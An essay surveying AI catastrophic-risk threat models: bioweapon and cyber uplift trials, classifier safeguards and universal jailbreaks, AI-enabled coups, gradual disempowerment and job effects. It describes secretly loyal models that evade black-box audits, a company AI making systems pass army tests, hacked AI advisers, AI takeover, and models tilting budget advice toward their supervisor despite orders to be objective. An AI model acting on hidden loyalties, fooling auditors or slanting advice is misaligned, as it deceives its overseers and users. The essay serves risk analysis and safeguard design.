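*Uplift* is the help that AI gives beyond what people could get from the internet. Sceptics argued in 2023 that there was none, because the dangerous information was already on Google. Amodei says that was never true, because some key steps and much of the practical know-how were missing. A better objection is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills, so information is not the main obstacle. The results of several relevant trials depend heavily on whether participants had to do laboratory work.

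In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Scores for written plans are weak evidence for that claim, because a plan can improve a lot and still fail.

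Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare the two. The AI models often did better alone than with novices, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

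Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to the leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked independently on five tasks representing parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The organisers had made assumptions about the results, and a separate group of forecasters had predicted them.

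| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, reports that the result surprised most of them and that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk.

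The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI, because only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI had doubled the odds of success, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group generally got further through the steps and did better at growing cells, an ordinary laboratory skill. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is well below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found for work on a computer.

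The novices' difficulties help explain the gap. The models were often wrong on one of the tasks, and a beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The objection that information is not the bottleneck holds up well for complete beginners using mid-2025 models, but it is less convincing for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

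Models have also improved. In 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced that April, without its safeguards, and six had only the internet. The Mythos group wrote significantly better plans. Their plans still averaged 4.3 errors that would each have guaranteed failure, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and no plan was complete. The study tested only written plans, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

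### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It later said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Acting before there is proof makes sense because proof takes so long. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR says the laboratory trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Developers could once cite biology tests on which AI did worse than experts, but AI now beats experts on most of them. Good safeguards also take months to build. If they turn out to be unnecessary, a company can relax them, having lost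 some money and frustrated some scientists, but if it waits for certainty, an attack might happen first.

The main new protection was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. They are meant to stop a model from giving long, connected sequences of dangerous help, and to stop *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that get around a model's safeguards across a whole subject. Amodei says the classifiers are generally highly robust, even against sophisticated attacks, and that for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users.

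Yet 89.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This is limited evidence against Anthropic's claim, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and its classifiers were not meant to block every piece of information. But it does show that an attacker could choose a less protected model. Amodei notes that some companies have no classifiers, and that those that do could save money by dropping them. Safeguards that run on a company's servers also don't apply to models that people can download and modify.

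Some developers now compare their models with what is already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, which tested whether its Beam model would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. This comparison is reasonable for judging one release, but it is a poor safety standard for a whole industry because each company could truthfully say that its model added only a little to the previous one while the total help available kept growing.

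### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks require no equivalent of laboratory skill, because an AI system can carry out the whole attack itself. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is one of the results that most closely match Amodei's argument about ability.

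AI models' ability to exploit software flaws improved suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 turned already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview gained this skill through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits.

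Outside tests supported much of this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level problems that no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reported that a later version did so in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

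Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one argument from sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating its model's abilities, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. That is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic's model was unique, but it is hardly reassuring for this threat model, because it means that more than one company had built the same ability.

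Amodei wrote in January that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale, including for state-sponsored espionage, and he expects AI to become the main means of cyberattack. This threat model concerns individuals and small groups rather than state-backed spies, so the spies' attacks are better evidence of what AI can do than of how many individuals would use it to cause harm.

The motive-and-ability argument requires only that AI let more people carry out existing kinds of attack, not that it invent new ones. Even if many more people carried out such attacks, that would be poor evidence that many want to commit mass murder, and Amodei himself thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people than biological attacks.

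### Offence and defence

If AI helps attackers, it should help defenders too. Which side gains more depends on the *balance of offence and defence*, meaning how hard it is to cause a given kind of harm compared with preventing it.

In software, defenders have some large advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and once someone has written a fix, copying it to every machine takes almost no effort. Carlini and colleagues point to *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers became an essential tool for defenders, although security experts once worried that they would help attackers. The researchers expect AI to follow the same course eventually, but warn that attackers could have the advantage for a while if AI companies are careless about releases. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview first to selected companies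 and open-source developers so they could fix important software.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws that AI finds. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Hospitals, small firms and public utilities may also be slow to install available fixes. The claim that defenders gain too is probably right for software in the long run, but attackers can exploit flaws until the fixes are installed.

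Biological attacks are harder to defend against. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they are extremely quick, much of the damage will already have happened. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but it does much less to speed up manufacturing it and reaching everyone who needs it. Amodei supports work on all of this but expects limited results, and he thinks prevention will have to be the main defence for now.

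His comparison is strongest once an agent is already spreading. Before that, attackers face most of the difficulties, since they have to get every step of a long process right, and the novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment, also avoid the problem of speed because they can be in place before anyone knows what the agent is. Amodei wants US law to require companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences. He regards this as an addition to safeguards on AI, because an attacker who gets past one might still be stopped by the other.

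### What still depends on future AI

The cyber part of this threat model depends little on future AI progress. Current systems already let people without security training produce working exploits, and would still do so if progress stopped. Better models could make it easier to attack well-defended systems, but AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not settle whether that model can already do this.

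Anthropic uses two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. In June, it had called its decision on the higher threshold for Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

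These are a company's judgements about what its models could do, and no one has demonstrated them by making a weapon. Amodei's full scenario, in which almost anyone can get reliable help from the first step to the last, still needs better AI, or at least AI that beginners can use much more effectively. His most extreme example is *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which might spread uncontrollably because nothing could digest them. This example requires models far beyond those of January 2026. Scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades". Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might shorten that considerably.

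Repeated laboratory trials could show how quickly the ability to cause mass harm is spreading, though better AI would not settle whether enough people have the motive. METR recommends running the trials about every six months. Now that there is a baseline for beginners, a future trial in which AI raised their success rate by, say, 15 percentage points would be much easier to interpret.

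## Leaders, companies and states that use AI to seize power

Someone who only wants to destroy can act almost alone, but anyone who wants to rule needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to take the capital, officials have to carry out orders, and workers have to keep the country running. Any of them can refuse, which has always limited what plotters and dictators could do. Powerful AI could do much of this work and might never refuse. In an *AI-enabled coup*, a person or small group uses AI to seize power over a country.

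Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this threat model in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. They assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

### How coups succeed and fail

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson described two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize power by force. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders did this.

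His account of military coups comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, so in a crisis each tries to be on the side that will win. The plotters' main task is to convince the army that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Sometimes they call the senior commanders together and declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support.

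A tenth of an army can defeat the rest even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because they don't know that most of the others do too, and asking around is dangerous. Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, which protects these countries from coups. There were more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but coups in mature democracies are rare.

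Plotters also need cooperation after they have taken power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread.

### What AI would change

An AI workforce could be *singularly loyal*, meaning that it obeys one leader ahead of the law or the institution. This can happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson thinks the US constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but he isn't confident that its text would rule out an army of robots that simply obeyed the president.

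AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve their institution while working for someone else. According to the report, the person most likely to arrange this is an executive at a leading AI company who has already replaced the staff with obedient AI. The executive could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. An army might eventually buy systems with this loyalty. It would test them first, but the company's own AI might already have put a great deal of effort into making sure they passed.

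The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the strongest AI. Rising costs or a government takeover of AI development could reduce the number of projects. Within a project, a chief executive could demand unmonitored access while employees lose theirs. Those with access could then use the AI to design weapons, break into computer systems or plan a political campaign, and their opponents would have no comparable AI.

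### Coups with and without robot soldiers

The report describes several ways to turn these advantages into a coup using military AI. In the simplest, a leader orders robots that already obey only that leader to carry it out. Someone outside the chain of command could do the same with robots that are secretly loyal to them.

A third method is to hack the robots. An attacker would normally struggle to break into many different systems at once, but if one company's AI had designed most of them, they might share the same flaws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that hacking, unlike other attacks on an army, gives the attacker control of the forces as well as disabling them.

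Plotters could also build an army in secret, using automated factories with no workers to report them. In the report's example, a government tries to break up an AI company that has become a monopoly, and the chief executive orders the company's robots to make swarms of tiny drones. This method requires the most from AI because the company would need a huge industrial base that nobody had inspected.

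None of these methods requires control of the whole army. Davidson told AXRP that having 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. So a rule requiring these systems to stay out of politics could help a plotter who has found a way around it for a few of them, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

AI could also help with familiar kinds of coups and democratic backsliding. A head of state could use it to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and find loopholes in the constitution. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. AI could replace officials who might refuse an improper order, including those who run elections. If a government came to depend on taxes from AI companies, it would have less financial reason to keep its citizens prosperous.

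The military version needs no robots either. If officers throughout an army relied on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it and use it to tell every officer that the coup already had broad support. This would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station Singh describes, but each officer would hear the message from an adviser they trusted.

This second route seems more plausible in the near term, because backsliding already happens and AI would only have to make it easier. AI may be better at some parts than others. Davidson was surprised by studies that found AI about as persuasive as the most persuasive people, but he expected skill at political strategy to come later because it is much harder to train.

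### Amodei's wider version

Amodei worries more about people who would use AI to gain power than about small groups that would use it to cause destruction. Besides coups, he is concerned that existing autocracies could use AI to repress their people more thoroughly, and that one country could use it to dominate all the others.

He names four tools. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so explicitly. A personal AI with years of information about its user could deliver propaganda. AI could also advise leaders on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck", including on how best to use the other three tools.

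Amodei ranks the actors by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. They have safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own people, but these could fail if the tools need only a few operators. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third.

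Amodei ranks AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. They have the data centres and the expertise, and some could try to manipulate many millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Forethought ranks company leaders higher, among the people most likely to stage a coup. The two rankings cover partly different risks, since a government that already has total control doesn't need a coup. Amodei also has a commercial interest in his ranking, because Anthropic supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies, and the ban he wants on selling chips to China would slow competitors.

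Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would prevent conquest. Powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible. An attacker would also need to be confident of almost complete success, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. He also argues that a country that falls to surveillance and propaganda may never reach a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. This argument assumes less about what the technology can do.

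Amodei's answer is to arm democracies with AI, within limits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that a state that wins the race with such a strategy may then face "snap coups" by whoever controls its AI. Amodei shares this concern. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's help.

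### The analogy with an AI takeover

Davidson and his co-authors see a close parallel between AI-enabled coups and the misaligned takeovers described earlier. In a coup that uses secret loyalties, the AI system's hidden goal comes from a person rather than an accident of training, but the rest of the scenario is much the same. Some precautions, such as auditing models for hidden goals and monitoring what they do, therefore work against both.

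*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile's 1973 coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, but this didn't protect him once the army turned against him. The coup shows how quickly a government can fall, but it isn't evidence that an AI system would want to overthrow one.

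Researchers dispute whether AI systems will seek power, but many people clearly do. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups the second most important AI risk, after takeover by AI systems, and thinks extra work on coups is worth more than extra work on takeover because fewer people are doing it. He also ranks coups above biological terrorism, partly because very few people want to kill everyone.

The analogy also fails on alignment. An AI system that reliably did what its developers wanted would not take over for its own ends, but it would be ideal for someone plotting a coup. Misalignment would deter the plotter only if it were obvious. Davidson points out that a president who wrongly believed a robot army was loyal might still stage a coup, then lose power to the robots. So solving alignment makes coups easier mainly by giving leaders good reason to trust their systems. Whom the AI is aligned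 with also matters, since a system that put the law first would refuse to take part.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the institute labels a rough research note, suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. This comparison is weak because neither the people who seize countries nor any AI systems that did so would be a random sample of their kind.

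### Research on hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secret loyalty as one that someone intentionally caused and kept undisclosed. It distinguishes these from open loyalties, which public scrutiny and market pressure might keep in check. The paper's summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes a case that looked like a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

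Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave small open models a loyalty to a particular politician that affected their behaviour only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only interact with the models could not reliably tell them from normal ones. Knowing which politician to ask about helped, but the auditors still usually failed. Checking the training data worked much better, but a senior executive who planted such a loyalty may also control who sees that data.

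These loyalties were cruder than those in Forethought's scenarios. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme persistently on someone's behalf, but thought models might gain these abilities soon.

A model may also favour its boss without anyone planning it. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. Cutting it would raise short-term profit, which sometimes decided whether the chief executive got a $250,000 bonus. The researchers told each model to be objective and varied whom it reported to.

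Scores for the advice ran from 0 (fund the investment fully) to 100 (cut it entirely). When the bonus was at stake, scores rose by 8.1 points for models that reported to the chief executive and 4.3 points for those that reported to an outside auditor. The gap of 3.8 points could be chance, but there was a larger gap in a follow-up with four of the models, where scores rose by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

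Three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to help the chief executive, and most of the eight were fairly old. Tilting a budget recommendation is also far less serious than helping with a coup. The result still matters for singular loyalty, because it suggests that a line in the instructions about who is in charge can shift a model's advice even when the same instructions require objectivity.

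### Proposed safeguards

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties into AI models. It also wants outside auditors to be able to examine a model's internal workings and training data, and security measures to hold even against the chief executive. Armies, it argues, should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no one person should be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove some of these protections, but still expects the protections to help because many would-be plotters act only if an easy opportunity comes up.

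Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise test attacks on AI developers, write voluntary security standards, set up a centre where companies and security agencies can share threat information, and fund research on detecting and controlling compromised models. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Some of these remedies conflict with remedies for other AI risks.

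Progress on transparency has been limited. In November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reported that companies disclose only voluntarily and sporadically how much of their own work they have handed to AI, and that each uses its own measures.

### Rivals, institutions and old risks

If everyone has powerful AI, people can use it to defend themselves against someone trying to seize power. Amodei agrees that this could work, but only if their AI is about as good and as plentiful as the plotter's. He worries that whoever has the best AI will increase their lead, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Even a balance of AI power between countries would not protect the citizens of an autocracy, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

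The objection is fairly strong against a coup by a company today, because several companies have models of similar ability. It is much weaker against a head of state whose robots already control the streets.

Others may doubt that software can defeat institutions that have soldiers and police. Arms manufacturers have always made dangerous weapons, yet Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He said this was because the weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and because a country buys from several suppliers, who would have to conspire. Fully autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI company could remove the second. Neither exists yet, so for now the objection is a good reason to doubt the robot-army scenarios. It is a weaker reason to doubt backsliding, in which a leader gradually takes over the institutions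 themselves.

Countries have often recovered from coups and tyrants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone is not a catastrophe, and that a threat model also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AI workers could make strikes useless, and that a ruler could replace even the supporters who helped with the coup. But this requires AI to run most of the economy and the state, which is far more than it would take to seize the capital. A coup could therefore succeed well before AI was able to make the new regime permanent, and some regimes would probably fall in the meantime, as the one in Ghana did.

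### How large a lead, and how many people replaced

The paths to power depend on different conditions.

| Path to power | Lead in AI over rivals | People AI must have replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that openly obey the leader | None | Enough soldiers to seize the capital |
| Robots with a secret loyalty | Enough to fool outside auditors | The same, plus developers who might notice |
| Hacked robots | Large, in hacking | Enough soldiers to seize the capital |
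| A secretly built army | Very large, in weapons and manufacturing | The plotter's own workforce |
| Gradual removal of checks | Helpful but not essential | Officials who would refuse |

The size of the advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. If ability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's AI 2^(L/d) times as capable. Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time at roughly four months, so a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 2.8 times as capable. If AI research sped up until ability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. These multiples do not translate directly into military strength, and the lead also has to last long enough to use. A hacker might need only days, while someone building an army would need the lead to last until the factories and robots were built.

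AI companies have gone furthest in replacing people with AI. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, and that AI led 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, but fewer are in a position to notice if an executive tampers with a model.

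Governments are much further behind. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but an official who uses AI can still refuse an order. Amodei wrote in January that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. Three of the five paths in the table require an army to have replaced a substantial number of soldiers with robots, so governments can still decide, before buying any, whom those robots will obey and who may inspect them.

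## A gradual loss of human influence without a takeover

People could lose control of their societies even if nobody tries to take it from them. In *gradual disempowerment*, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture, and people lose influence as all three stop depending on them. This only requires companies, officials and consumers to keep choosing whatever is cheaper or works better.

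*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, introduced the idea under that name. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because none of them could run without people, and that this dependence weakens each time AI replaces people. The loss of human influence could become worldwide and permanent, and they think it could plausibly end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. In their view, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

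### How the economy, the state and culture stop needing people

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers influence what other firms produce by spending those wages. Once AI can do a job better or more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff will tend to lose business to one that doesn't. AI also takes over economic decisions, such as what to invest in.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. A state that no longer needed its citizens' labour might resemble a *rentier state*, which earns most of its income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that a government funded by taxes on AI would lose its incentive to look after its people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so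 the source of a state's income may matter less where citizens already have strong institutions.

Culture has depended on people too. A set of ideas that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would not have lasted long, but that limit disappears if AI does the work. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and some of it could exploit their weaknesses. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human influence starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already shifted election results. This claim is hard to establish, and in 2025 Bales judged it plausible that disinformation campaigns, at least, had so far had little effect on elections.

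Normally, people who lose influence in one of these systems can use another to get it back. Workers with little bargaining power can vote for labour laws, and citizens with a bad government can strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these remedies at the same time. People without jobs cannot strike, a government that doesn't need them has less reason to restrict AI, and looser rules speed up the replacement of workers. AI-made culture could also persuade people that handing over power is sensible, or make it harder for them to organise.

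The same links could also protect people, who start out with both votes and money and can use each to defend the other. So the argument works only if AI erodes people's influence faster than they can use what remains to defend it.

People could lose influence in this way without losing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work expresses different values from the work people would do on their own. If such teams outcompete all-human ones, a growing share of important work will drift away from human values.

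### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gave an earlier account of a catastrophe with no clear moment of defeat. Machine learning relies on trial and error, so it works best for goals that someone can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime.

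As AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, those targets move further from what people wanted. For a while people notice the gap and correct it. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and the job of correction also goes to AI that pursues measurable targets.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". People really would be getting richer for a while, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. A country that slowed the process would fall behind economically and militarily.

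He was describing what happens if developers fail at *intent alignment*, which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers largely succeed. In the second part of *What failure looks like*, AI systems that seek influence eventually stop cooperating with people. In the comments on the post, Christiano told the researcher Carl Shulman that a robot takeover would follow the slow phase fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. So he was partly explaining how a takeover becomes possible. He thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

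### Harms that make one another worse

Bales calls his threat model a *polycrisis*. It assumes a world in which many actors hold power, people can keep up with change and no AI agent has limitless goals. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, that these harms will make one another worse, and that the total will be large enough to cause a catastrophe or to be one. The model differs from a list of problems because Bales claims that the factors together will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

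His main reason is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and coup attempts. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in the British health system. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is. The rich can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to do so.

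Bales sees three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could end up with nearly all the power. Competing groups could hand most decisions to AI, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or AI systems could take over a weakened society that would have resisted them when it was healthy.

Harms can also offset one another. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. He sets such cases aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, so his model gives little idea of how likely a polycrisis is.

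Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a broader distinction. In the *decisive* hypothesis, a sudden large event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, destroys humanity or its prospects. In the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. In her example, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals break into household devices, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible.

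This is a thought experiment, so the 40% is not a forecast. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions become fragile and collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions could keep working very efficiently without serving people. Making institutions sturdier would help prevent a collapse, but it could make those that have stopped serving people even harder to change.

### Amodei on work and wealth

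Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, even while economic growth sped up. He thinks growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some critics had overlooked the one-to-five-year range in his prediction.

His argument starts with how automation usually affects workers. When machines do 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. More generally, if people still do a fraction *s* of the work, each can produce 1/*s* times as much as before, and wages tend to rise. These gains stop when *s* reaches zero, and people then move to other work. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, but only a few percent do now, and the farmers' descendants found jobs in factories and offices.

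Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" that workers won't adapt to AI as they did to farm machinery, because AI is improving much faster and leaves them less time. It also covers most mental abilities. A graduate who can't find work in finance would normally try consulting or law, but AI may disrupt all three at once and also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Companies usually fix AI's weaknesses within months, so people can't rely on work that it does badly. Amodei also worries that AI is overtaking the least able workers first and moving up to the most able, which could leave some people with nothing to retrain for.

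Economists can reply with the law of *comparative advantage*. Even if AI is better than people at everything, both gain when people specialise in the work where they are least far behind. Amodei accepts the logic but thinks it starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Even small costs of dealing with people could then outweigh the gains, and wages could be very low.

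He also fears for democracy, which he thinks ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. Without that leverage, a few very rich people could control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. This fear is that some people will lose power to others, which is narrower than the fear that everyone will lose it.

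Amodei comes closest to the cultural part of gradual disempowerment in a catch-all section on "indirect effects". People could become addicted to AI, or join a religion that AI invented. An AI could watch someone's every move and tell them what to do and say, giving them a "good" life without freedom or pride in what they achieve. Ordinary business incentives could lead to all of this, and everyone involved might nominally consent. He also worries that people may struggle to find a purpose, and that rapid advances in biology could go wrong, for example if attempts to make people smarter also made them less stable. He offers these as examples of what to watch for and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

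### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026, the evidence that AI was affecting young workers was mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that there was no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

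Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else probably caused at least part of the Canadian decline. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs, as the French study did, helps to rule out a general slowdown, but not one that happened to hit offices and software firms hardest.

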